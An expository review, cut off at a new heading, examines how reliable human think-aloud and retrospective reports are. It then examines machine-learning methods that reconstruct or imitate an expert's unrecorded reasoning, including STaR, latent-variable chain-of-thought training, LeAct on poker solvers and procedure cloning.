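Even a good concurrent report has gaps, and practice makes them larger. Ericsson and Simon compare a practiced skill to a compiled computer program, which typically runs about ten times faster than an interpreted one but doesn't leave its intermediate results available for inspection. If practiced steps similarly leave no intermediate results in short-term memory, a novice can report steps that an expert can't.

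Several experiments fit this prediction. In one, people learned to pair syllables, often with the help of a third item that linked the two. After ten extra rounds of practice, they reported fewer of these links. In another, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all rearranged in the same simple way. They came to prefer solutions that fit the pattern, but didn't report noticing it. When the rearrangement was more complicated, and presumably took some working out, people did notice it.

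These laboratory tasks were too short for participants to become experts. The closest evidence about real experts comes from Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess. Grandmasters who thought aloud about a position tended to leave out the information that led them straight to a move. This is a problem for learners, who usually prefer to copy experts.

A thought's absence from a think-aloud report is therefore only weak evidence that the demonstrator didn't have it. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a transcript fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. A Game of 24 player who says "I need an 8" was very probably looking for an 8, but a player who never says so may have been looking for one too.

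### Explanations that people make up

Much of the distrust of verbal reports goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but no one mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all of them said no, often with a worried look.

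In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students hardly ever gave the word pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

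Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions as an outsider would, by asking themselves what would plausibly cause the behavior. An unpublished experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Participants read a job applicant's file, which varied in five ways, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of the five facts had influenced their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings.

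The participants' reports correlated with the facts' real effects at 0.94 for ratings of intelligence, but at only −0.31 for likability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The outsiders' guesses matched the participants' reports for all four qualities, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. So the participants seemed to know nothing about their own judgments that an outsider could not have guessed. But a later reanalysis disputed the statistics and found signs that the participants had some access to their own reasons.

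Some of the explanations may also have been more accurate than they look. If the word pairs raised the frequency of an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave it would have done so anyway. For them, liking the box may have been the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the factor they manipulated was often only one of several causes. They also concede that people might report accurately if an experimenter interrupted them mid-process and told them to pay attention to it.

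Ericsson and Simon replied that these experiments seldom asked people to recall their thoughts. Many asked why someone had behaved a certain way, or how they would have behaved in other circumstances. In many cases the influence showed up only when the experimenter compared groups of people, and no participant could have remembered that comparison. The questions also often came after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory.

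Ericsson and Simon reinterpret one of the best-known examples in the same way. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many got the idea of swinging one cord like a pendulum shortly after Maier brushed against it and set it moving, but fewer than a third mentioned this hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who remembered reaching the solution in several steps reported the hint, while those who didn't report it remembered the solution coming to them all at once.

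The experiments therefore discredit people's after-the-fact explanations of what caused their responses. Buller also treats the experiments as general grounds for doubting think-aloud transcripts. That seems too strong, since the shoppers, students and puzzle solvers all answered questions after they had responded, and nobody recorded them thinking aloud as they decided.

### Defending a choice they never made

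Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but not which individuals had given a false one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify those individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

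People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting everyone who claimed afterward to have noticed something. They noticed somewhat more when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Most people explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found the ones that did just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Judging an explanation by how convincing it sounds is therefore unreliable.

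Later experiments found the same effect with other senses. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switched the samples before asking for reasons. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people fail to spot false feedback about their choices even when they know to look for it.

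In the choice blindness experiment, the experimenters asked participants about one particular choice immediately after they made it, so the faulty explanations cannot be blamed on delay or a general question, a defense the earlier debate had left open. The result therefore discredits people's explanations of their reasons even when given immediately. It is weaker evidence against retrospective reports of what someone noticed or considered, which the experimenters did not ask for. Some participants' answers fit only the face they had originally picked, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph they were then shown looked solemn. The experiment did not test concurrent reports, since participants chose in silence.

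Better questioning may help. *A first person access* describes a version of the experiment in which an expert interviewer helped people describe how they had made some of their choices. With this help, they detected 80% of the swaps, compared with about 20% in the original procedure. But people can detect a swap just by remembering which face they picked, and they may still be wrong about why they picked it.

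### Thinking aloud on a large scale

Transcripts take so long to analyze that classic think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants. Wurgaft and colleagues tried to remove this limit in their Game of 24 study. They assigned 640 people to think aloud while working on ten problems each, and 60 others to play without any instruction to talk. Players had three minutes per problem. Software monitored speech and prompted anyone who went quiet.

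The silent players solved 53% of their problems, and those who thought aloud solved 49% of the same problems. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.067), but the sample of 60 silent players is too small to rule out a small drop in accuracy from thinking aloud. Thinking aloud clearly slowed people down, from an average of 117.7 seconds to 125.1.

The researchers also checked whether talking changed which problems were hard, which would suggest that people were solving them differently. They drew small groups of players at random and compared the groups' success rates on each problem. These rates correlated at 0.83 between two groups of talkers and at 0.79 between talkers and silent players, which is not a significant difference. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts this result for putting thoughts into words. But two groups could find the same problems hard while searching in different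 orders.

A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned each transcript into a *search graph*. Each point in the graph is the set of numbers the player still has, and each link is an operation. For example, a player with 3, 4, 5 and 8 who says "8 minus 5" moves to a point with 3, 3 and 4. If a player names a target, such as a 4 and a 6, the graph has a link leading backward from 24.

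In 1,240 of the 6,400 trials, almost a fifth, the player said nothing relevant to the problem despite the prompts. Excluding these trials and a smaller number of others left 4,947 trials from 541 people. The results therefore describe people who find it reasonably natural to talk while they calculate.

To check the coding, two of the researchers drew graphs by hand for 50 randomly chosen trials. This took each of them more than eight hours on average, so the full set would have taken about 816 hours. Claude coded the full set in under two hours for $74. All seven language models the team tried agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, although there was a lot of overlap for the best three models.

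Agreement between coders leaves some errors undetected. The language model was given both the transcript and the player's submitted answer, so it could add steps that the player entered but never said aloud. The human coders had the same information and could make the same mistake. An automatic check also sent graphs with wrong arithmetic back for correction, which may have removed some of the players' own slips as well as the model's. Some remarks also cannot be represented in such a graph. Wurgaft and colleagues give the example of "There has to be some multiplication here", which describes a plan but not an operation.

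The graphs still show things that answers alone could not. Players solved 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. The graph contains no division in 47% of the failures on these division problems. The researchers infer that many people fail because they never consider dividing. That is plausible, but a player might have considered division and dismissed it without saying so.

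The same caution applies to working backward, since players may have had intermediate targets more often than they mentioned them. They solved 65% of problems when they mentioned one target, 53% when they mentioned none, and 47% when they mentioned several. Perhaps having a target helps, and mentioning several is a sign that the player is struggling. But this pattern was weaker or disappeared when other language models, which made more errors, did the coding.

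### Does a better fit mean a truer model?

Think-aloud transcripts might help to decide between procedures that produce the same choices. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested this with 72 people who thought aloud before making 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote short programs to predict each person's choices, and repeatedly tried to improve on the best program so far. In one condition the model saw only some of the person's choices, and in the other it also saw the transcripts.

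The researchers scored every program on ten choices the language model had not seen. The score rewards accurate prediction and penalizes extra parameters. Programs written with the help of transcripts scored significantly better on average and did better for 59.7% of participants.

The researchers then sorted the programs by structure. *Integrated utility* programs combine the amounts and probabilities of each gamble into an overall value before comparing the gambles. *Explicit comparator* programs calculate the difference between the two values directly. *Rule-based* programs apply conditions, such as treating a gamble differently if it involves a loss. For 69.4% of participants, the best program with transcripts belonged to a different class from the best program without them. The most common change was from explicit comparator to integrated utility.

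Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that transcripts reveal mechanisms that choices alone cannot. But the percentages correspond to 50 people whose class changed and 43 whose fit improved, so at least seven people changed class without any improvement in fit.

A difference in class may not even be a difference in predictions. Suppose that one program gives the gambles values U_A and U_B and chooses by the Boltzmann rule, while another first calculates U_A − U_B. The probability of choosing A is

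e^(U_A) / (e^(U_A) + e^(U_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_A − U_B))),

so if the two programs calculate the values in the same way, they predict exactly the same choices. Xie and colleagues argue that the changes they found are real differences in organization and not just different ways of writing the code, but a program's organization can differ without its output differing.

The held-out choices are also a weaker test than the term "held-out" suggests. The language model never saw them, but the search used them to decide which program to improve on next and which to report at the end. Both conditions had the same advantage, so the comparison is still meaningful, but the scores probably overstate how well the programs would predict entirely new choices.

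Xie and colleagues do not report two controls that would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to run the search twice without transcripts and count how many participants change class. A language model's answers vary, and if half of the participants changed class between identical runs, 69.4% would be much less striking. The second is to give the language model a different participant's transcripts. These would still mention gains, losses and probabilities, which might help it write better programs in general, but they would contain nothing about the person whose choices it had to predict. If the fit improved just as much, the benefit would not come from that person's thoughts.

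If the transcripts passed both tests, they would contain information about how the individual chooses. Researchers would still need other evidence to show that the program matches the person's procedure. They could use artificial demonstrators that describe their steps and run known code, and see whether the method recovers the right class. With people, they could test predictions that the search had not used. For example, someone who follows a rule that ignores probabilities should seldom look at them, and researchers could check this with an eye tracker.

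### Think-aloud reports written by a model

Recording people is slow, so researchers and designers of teaching software might want a language model to play the student. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) compared a model's remarks with 630 remarks from ten students, nearly all undergraduates, who had talked while solving chemistry problems with a computer tutor. They told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. They gave it the student's previous remark, either alone or with the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

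GPT-4.1's remarks were much longer than the students' and slightly less varied in vocabulary. They were also closer in meaning to the preceding context. Borchers and colleagues scored this similarity on a scale that generally runs from 0 for unrelated text to 1 for identical text, and the model's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students' own next remarks. With the fuller context, the gap grew to 0.44. In one case, a student had said only "Two atoms", and the model responded by working through the whole problem.

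The model also overestimated how often students would get the next step right. It put the probability at 69% on average, and at 83% with the fuller context, but the students got about 36% of the steps right. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2, showed the same tendencies.

The study covers one subject and ten students, and the researchers deliberately gave the model minimal instructions. A newer model, or one trained on real transcripts, might do better. But anyone using these simulated remarks to study how beginners think would conclude that beginners reason in complete, orderly steps. Borchers and colleagues suspect that the model learned this style from the solutions in its training data, which experts wrote after working out the answer.

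## Reconstructing reasoning that was never written down

Think-aloud studies need a demonstrator who is present and willing to talk, but most proofs, programs and expert decisions reach a learner without any such record. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that the missing reasoning matters most when a problem is hard. A textbook solution to a routine algebra exercise shows roughly the steps anyone would take to solve it, so a language model that learns to write such solutions also learns a usable method. But a solution to a hard problem usually comes from a long search that the published version leaves out.

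Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line passes through one of a finite set of points, no three of which lie on a line. It rotates clockwise around that point until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The problem is to show that you can choose the starting point and line so that every point becomes the pivot infinitely often. A starting line with about half of the points on each side works. The line keeps this split as it turns, and it eventually points in every direction. Every other point also has a line through it that splits the set this way. When the rotating line is parallel to that line, the two must coincide, so the rotating line passes through the point.

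The proof is a few sentences long and uses no advanced mathematics, but only a handful of the contestants found it. According to Xiang and colleagues, most tried standard tools, such as the convex hull (the outline of the set), without success. Those who succeeded experimented with the geometry. The proof opens by halving the points, a step that makes little sense to someone who doesn't yet know how the proof ends. The solution is widely available online, but there is hardly any discussion of why the other approaches fail.

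Xiang and colleagues represent the author's process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a),

where q is the question, the s's are the published steps, a is the answer, and the z's are thoughts that nobody wrote down. A model trained on published solutions has to get from q to s₁ without the z's. As evidence, they note that OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, outperformed other language models by more on harder problems. This fits the argument, but o1 differed from the other models in more than the length of its reasoning.

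### A sum over unseen reasoning

One way to learn from such data is to treat the missing text as a latent variable. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, do this for questions with known answers. If x is the question, y the answer and z a reasoning text, the probability that a model gives the answer y is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z),

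where the sum covers every text the model might write before answering.

Suppose a demonstrator given the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 entered (13 − 9) × (10 − 4), and a student model receives the same numbers. The student tries differences in 30% of its reasoning texts, and half of those lead to the demonstrator's answer. It works back from 4 × 6 in 10% of its texts, and 80% of those lead to the answer. The other 60% do something else, and 5% of those lead to the answer. The student therefore reaches the demonstrator's answer with probability 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.26. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it tried differences, given that it reached this answer, is 0.15 / 0.26, or 58%.

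That figure describes the student. If another student worked backward in 30% of its texts and tried differences in 10%, the same calculation would give a 75% probability for working backward, even though the demonstrator and the answer are the same. The result is evidence about the demonstrator only if the student's habits resemble the demonstrator's.

Training adjusts the student's parameters, θ, to make the average of log p(y | x) over all the questions as large as possible. Phan and colleagues assume that anyone can read the answer off the end of the text, so p(y | x, z) is 1 if the text ends in y and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust θ, is then

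∇ log p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x, y) ∇ log p(z | x).

The probability p(y | x) is the sum of p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) over all reasoning texts z. The gradient of log p(y | x) is the gradient of this sum divided by the sum. The gradient of each p(z | x) equals p(z | x) times the gradient of log p(z | x). In each term, the gradient of log p(z | x) is therefore multiplied by p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / p(y | x), which by Bayes' rule is p(z | x, y). So the student should make each reasoning text more likely in proportion to how probable that text is given the answer.

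Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts just 100 items long. The simplest approximation is to have the student attempt the question many times and keep the texts that end in the right answer. These are fair samples from p(z | x, y), but a student that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs a thousand attempts, on average, to produce one. The method therefore yields the least training data for hard questions, which are the ones the student could learn most from.

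### Reasoning backward from a known answer

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this shortage by giving the student the correct answer as a hint on questions it gets wrong, then having it write a justification for that answer. One sample question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. The researchers then delete the hint and fine-tune the student on the justification "as if the model had come up with" it unaided. They call this step *rationalization*.

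A student trained only on its own successful attempts scored 68.8% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, and adding rationalization raised this to 72.5%. Fine-tuning on answers alone gave 60.0%. Rationalization also made the student learn addition faster, but it made almost no difference on school mathematics problems (10.7% with it, 10.1% without).

STaR checks only the final answer, and a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers with poor reasoning behind them. Some texts contained the claims that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it, but no explanation of why the option has it. The students could evidently learn from a collection that included such texts.

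Phan and colleagues identify another weakness in STaR, which is that it in effect maximizes p(y | x) rather than log p(y | x). The gradient of p(y | x) is p(y | x) times the gradient of log p(y | x), so, other things being equal, a question the student answers correctly 1% of the time has a fiftieth of the influence of one it answers correctly half the time. As a result, the student may stop improving on hard questions.

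Phan and colleagues also tried training a guide model to write reasoning texts while it could see the answer. At first, the texts often shrank until they were empty. After careful tuning, the guide wrote almost exactly what a model without the answer would have written, including the mistakes, and then added the correct answer at the end. In one run, the measured difference between the two models' writing was 0.61 for everything before the final answer and 42.5 for the final answer.

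The method Phan and colleagues settled on stores one successful text per question and replaces it whenever the student produces another. In their tests, the student was a language model that learned a short numerical prompt for school mathematics problems. It solved 74.7% of new problems when it learned from its own texts with this method, compared with 58.6% when it learned from solutions written by people. They suggest that imitating human solutions puts too much weight on how people express themselves.

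### Inferring the thoughts behind existing text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, applied the idea to ordinary documents, which have no question and no answer to check. They divided mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences. They gave GPT-4o-mini each passage and the text before it, and asked it to write the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind the passage. They then trained a small language model (1.1 billion parameters) on the passages together with what GPT-4o-mini had written.

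All the models in the comparison processed the same total amount of text. Most used the same limited set of web pages, but one received new pages throughout.

| Training text | Competition problems (MATH) | School problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Fresh pages, never repeated | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |
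| Thoughts paired with their own passages | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The inferred thoughts were clearly useful, but on the competition problems, most of the gain remained when they were paired with unrelated passages. The model seems to have benefited mainly from reading a lot of clear mathematical reasoning by GPT-4o-mini. On the school problems, it mattered much more that each thought was paired with its own passage. Even so, a thought can help a model understand a passage without having occurred to the passage's author.

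Ruan and colleagues next had the small model generate its own thoughts, after an initial round of training on GPT-4o-mini's. The model wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage. If Z is the thought and X the passage, the weight of a candidate is

w = p(Z) × p(X | Z) / q(Z | X),

where p(Z) is the probability that the model would have this thought before seeing the passage, and q(Z | X) is the probability that it would write the thought after seeing it. The researchers picked one candidate at random in proportion to these weights. A thought that simply copied the passage would make the passage very easy to predict, but the model would hardly ever have produced it beforehand, so its weight would be low.

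Scores on the competition problems rose for three rounds and then leveled off. Considering more candidates per passage also helped. The model got worse from round to round at school problems when it was given a few worked examples, perhaps because so much mathematical text had weakened its grasp of everyday language. This decline disappeared after fine-tuning on school problems.

Others have reconstructed the reasoning behind longer works. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) describes a search for the reasoning text that makes a known good answer easiest for a model to predict. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, applied the same criterion to about 300,000 software projects. They gave a language model each finished project and had it simulate a developer planning the project, reading files and writing code. They replaced the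 simulated code with the real code, then kept revisions to the simulated thoughts that made the real code easier to predict. On six averages from tests of understanding long texts, a model trained on the revised versions scored 0.2 to 1.7 points higher than one trained on the raw code.

Zeng and colleagues try to reconstruct the planning, debugging and revision that a finished project doesn't show. But they insert the finished code at every writing step, so their simulated developer gets each file right the first time, and the reconstruction leaves out any bugs that the real developers wrote and fixed.

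The selection criterion also works against failed attempts. A paragraph about convex hulls does not make the windmill proof easier to predict, so a search for the most helpful text gains nothing by keeping it. The full sum over reasoning texts avoids this bias because it weights a text that goes wrong, recovers and reaches the answer by how often the student would write it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) compared reconstructed traces with a model's real ones and found that they overlapped only partly, but that students sometimes learned more from the reconstructions, which tended to omit the dead ends. Reconstruction can therefore produce good teaching material without restoring the search that Xiang and colleagues found missing.

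### Scoring explanations of an expert's action

*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the latent-variable approach to experts that produce only actions. Most of these experts are programs that compute strategies for poker and similar games. A good poker player varies their actions, so the program gives a probability for every legal action in each situation. The student is Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters.

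Each round of training has four stages:

1. The student sees a situation and a description of the expert's strategy, such as "Fold often; call sometimes; raise never". It writes eight explanations of why this strategy is best.
2. The researchers score each explanation by how much it raises the student's own probability of choosing the expert's action.
3. They keep the two highest-scoring explanations for each situation, provided that the scores are positive.
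4. They fine-tune the student to write these explanations from the situation alone and follow them with the expert's exact probabilities. The student also practices writing explanations from the description, which prepares it for the next round.

The score for an explanation z of action y in situation x is

Δ = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x).

The first term uses the probability the student gives the action after reading the explanation. The second uses the student's average probability for the action over four reasoning texts it writes without help. Suppose the expert folds, and the student on its own would fold with probability 0.20. An explanation that raises this to 0.60 scores ln(0.60 / 0.20) = ln 3, or about 1.10. One that lowers it to 0.15 scores ln 0.75, or about −0.29, and the researchers discard it.

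When the expert mixes actions, the score is an average over those actions, weighted by the expert's probabilities. For example, an expert might fold 70% of the time and call 30%, while without the explanation, the student would fold with probability 0.40, call with 0.40 and raise with 0.20. An explanation that changes the student's probabilities to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 scores 0.7 ln 1.5 + 0.3 ln 0.75, or about 0.20. One that changes them to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 raises the probability of folding much further, but scores about −0.09 because it nearly eliminates calling.

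The score is one part of a longer formula. An explanation's full weight, as in Ruan and colleagues' method, is proportional to

e^Δ × p(z | x) / q(z | x, y),

where q(z | x, y) is the probability of writing the explanation after seeing the expert's strategy. Yang and colleagues leave out the fraction, which is hard to compute, and argue that it should vary little between candidates because all of them explain the same action.

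But the fraction penalizes explanations that just state the answer. In the folding example, suppose one candidate says only that an expert would fold here, which raises the student's probability from 0.20 to 0.95. It scores 1.56, higher than the earlier candidate's 1.10. Suppose also that the student would be 1,000 times less likely to write this sentence without seeing the strategy, but only 10 times less likely to write the earlier explanation. The full weights are then 4.75 / 1,000, or about 0.005, and 3 / 10, or 0.3, so the earlier, more informative explanation gets much more weight.

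Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by describing the strategy in words, so the student can't copy exact probabilities from its instructions. They also found that in two poker games, explanations that quoted the solver's numbers scored lower on average than those that didn't. But an explanation could still give the answer away in words. The high-scoring explanation they print discusses the cards and the opponent's bet, then concludes that the student should "lean toward folding, mix in calls, and rarely raise", which is almost the description the student started from. Scoring the same text without its last sentence would show how much the discussion of the cards contributes.

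### Poker and robotics results

Yang and colleagues compared LeAct with two other ways of training the same student. The first, behavior cloning, used no reasoning text. In the second, *expert iteration*, the student reasoned forward eight times without seeing the expert's strategy, and the researchers kept the two texts whose stated probabilities were closest to the expert's. LeAct and expert iteration both started from a student already trained on reasoning texts from larger language models.

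The table gives the results when the student reasons once in each situation. The numbers measure how much a perfect opponent could gain by exploiting the student's strategy, so lower is better and zero is ideal. The three-player game uses a related measure. Leduc is a simplified form of poker.

| Game | Situations | Behavior cloning | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, small deck | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
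| Leduc, medium deck | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc, large deck | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Three-player Leduc | 13,878 | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

Behavior cloning did best with the small deck and slightly better than LeAct with the medium one. Yang and colleagues attribute this to memorization, which becomes harder as the number of situations grows. In the other three games, LeAct did much better than both alternatives.

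Memorization cannot explain success in situations the student has never seen. The researchers trained students on Leduc hands using only the ranks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, then tested them on 3, 5, 7, 9 and jack. They measured the distance between the student's probabilities and the solver's, which is zero when the two match. LeAct scored 0.716, compared with 2.071 for expert iteration and 2.110 for behavior cloning. A distance of 0.716 means that, on a geometric average, the student gives the solver's actions about 49% of the probability that the solver gives them. For expert iteration, the figure is about 13%. LeAct generalized much better than the alternatives but remained far from the solver.

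LeAct also did best in Flop Hold'em, a version of poker with about a billion situations. Its distance from the solver on unseen situations was 0.0019, compared with 0.0053 for expert iteration and 0.0145 for cloning. In direct play, it beat each by about 0.06 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger forced bet).

To test whether the score matters, the researchers trained two students on explanations from the same set for medium-deck Leduc. The first student received the highest-scoring explanation for each situation, and the second received one chosen at random. The first student was harder to exploit. Because everything else was the same, this is good evidence that the score identifies explanations that are useful for training.

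The comparison with expert iteration is harder to interpret. LeAct trains the student to output the solver's probabilities, while expert iteration trains it to output the probabilities in its own best attempts. Yang and colleagues tried all four combinations on the medium deck:

| Source of the reasoning | Target: solver's probabilities | Target: student's own |
|---|---|---|
| LeAct | 0.157 | 1.057 |
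| Expert iteration | 1.028 | 0.443 |

LeAct outperformed the other method with its usual target but did worse when both methods used the student's own probabilities. In the second comparison, 93.6% of LeAct's explanations restated the solver's probabilities word for word. So LeAct's advantage depends on the right target as well as good explanations. LeAct also trained on twice as many examples per round, because the student practiced writing explanations in both directions.

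The robotics results are mixed. In a simulation, a robot arm had to put cubes in specified positions, and the experts were other language models that had completed some of the tasks. These experts supplied a single action at each step, so the researchers scored explanations by how closely the student's action matched the expert's. On 26 tasks that the experts had solved, the LeAct student placed an average of 35% of the cubes correctly in a single attempt, down from 54% before training. When only the best of 64 attempts on each task counted, training raised the figure from 82% to 89%. Training made the student's attempts more varied but less reliable, which helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked. On 20 tasks that no expert had solved, the LeAct student placed 58% of the cubes correctly, compared with 48% for the student it started from and 44% for expert iteration.

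### An expert that never reasoned in words

Yang and colleagues conclude that the student can recover "the reasoning trace these experts cannot articulate". This wording is misleading for the poker solver. The solver repeatedly simulates the game against itself. For each situation, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, and it shifts probability toward the actions with the highest totals. It ends up with a table of numbers and never reasons about what an opponent's bet reveals or whether weaker hands will fold.

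The explanations do consider such things. According to one that scored well, betting after a check is evidence of a stronger hand, and raising is unattractive because stronger hands will continue while weaker ones often fold. The language models presumably learned this vocabulary from human writing about poker. The solver contained no text for the explanation to match, so the explanation cannot be a record of the solver's reasoning, however much it helps the student.

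Some weaker claims still hold, whether or not the expert had any thoughts. The method finds text that makes the expert's action easier for this particular student to predict, since that is what the score measures. The random-selection test shows that such text is also better for training, and the results on new card ranks show that the resulting skill extends beyond the examples.

An explanation may also be right about why an action is good, which is a fact about poker and not about the solver's history. The claim that stronger hands tend to continue against a raise can be true even if the solver doesn't represent it anywhere. LeAct doesn't check such claims directly, but researchers could. If the explanation for a fold is that the player's card does not match the card on the table, they could look up the same situation with a matching card and see whether the solver still folds. A series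 of such checks could establish which features the action depends on, which a learner may want to infer, but not how the solver took those features into account.

A human expert does have thoughts to recover, but LeAct would have no better access to them, because it uses only the situation, the expert's action probabilities and the student. If a person played with exactly the same probabilities as the solver, the student would receive the same instructions, write explanations with the same probabilities and give them the same scores. The two experts are weakly equivalent, in the sense used earlier, so LeAct cannot distinguish between them, although they choose their actions in completely different ways.

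Which explanations the researchers keep depends on the student. If a student would already fold with probability 0.90, an explanation that brings it to 0.60 scores −0.41 and the researchers discard it, even though it scored 1.10 for the weaker student. The surviving explanations therefore change as training progresses, while the expert stays the same. This makes sense for teaching, where a good explanation depends on what the student already knows, but a record of the expert's reasoning should not change with the student.

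The latent-variable formula could support a stronger claim about people if researchers fitted its starting probabilities, p(z | x), to think-aloud transcripts from the Game of 24. The model would then try differences and work backward about as often as players do, and Bayes' rule would estimate how players tend to reach a given answer. Two players who entered the same answer would still receive the same estimate. Researchers would need evidence that differs between the two to tell them apart, such as pauses, eye movements or the order of key presses.

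## Training on the steps as well as the result

When a demonstrator leaves a record of its steps, a learner can train on the record instead of reconstructing the reasoning from actions alone. *Process supervision* means training on, or scoring, the intermediate steps of a solution, while *outcome supervision* uses only the final result. In process supervision, a learner can either copy the recorded steps or produce its own and receive a score for each one. Only copying ties the learner to what a particular demonstrator did, because a score measures how good a step is regardless of who took it.

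### Copying a search through a maze

*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) studies imitation when the demonstrator is a program. Its main example is *breadth-first search*, which finds a shortest route through a maze. The program marks every cell one move from the start, then every cell two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Then it traces the route back to the start.

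Suppose an agent stands at A, with a dead end, B, to its left and an open cell, C, to its right. The goal, G, is directly above C. The search stores its marks in a grid, and snapshots of the grid give this record:

| Snapshot | What the search has just marked |
|---|---|
| x₀ | Nothing yet; the grid shows only the walls, the agent and the goal |
| x₁ | B, reached by going left, and C, reached by going right |
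| x₂ | G, reached by going up from C |
| x₃ | G, as the end of the route |
| x₄ | C, as part of the route |
| x₅ | A, as part of the route, with the action "right" |

Behavior cloning ignores the snapshots and learns only that this map goes with "right". *Procedure cloning* trains a network to predict each snapshot from the one before it, and the action *a* from the last one, by minimizing

−log p(a | x_L) − Σ log p(x_l | x_(l−1)).

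At test time the student receives only a new map. It generates its own snapshots until one marks the agent's cell as part of the route, and then takes the action recorded there.

If the goal were above B instead, the right action would be "left", and a student that had memorized the first map could not know this. But the rule for getting from one snapshot to the next would be the same, since the search always marks the open cells next to those it has already marked. A student that has learned this rule can apply it to any maze.

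The results fit this explanation. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues trained students on up to 40 mazes and tested them on ten new ones. Procedure cloning had a 100% success rate on the new mazes. Behavior cloning solved nearly all of its training mazes but scored 0% on new mazes of the larger size (32 by 32 cells). Another student learned to predict the same snapshots as a separate task but didn't use them to choose its action. This helped in small mazes but not in large ones, which suggests that the extra information was not enough and the student had to go through the steps to reach the action.

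This is the most favorable case for checking whether a student has acquired a demonstrator's procedure, because the demonstrator's operations are known. A researcher can test fidelity directly by running the search and the student on the same new maze and comparing their snapshots one by one. But even a perfect match would show only that the snapshots agree. A typical breadth-first search handles cells one at a time, whereas the network updates the whole grid at once, so they follow the same procedure only if we count each expansion of the search as a single step.

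The record can also leave out most of the procedure. In one study using miniature Atari games, the demonstrator was a Monte Carlo tree search, which was too complicated to record in full. The researchers kept only the best sequence of moves it found, listed backward from the final position, so the student's training data omitted the moves that the search had considered and rejected. The student outscored the search in versions of the games where the previous action sometimes repeated at random, which means the two were not even weakly equivalent.

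### Thoughts translated from a program

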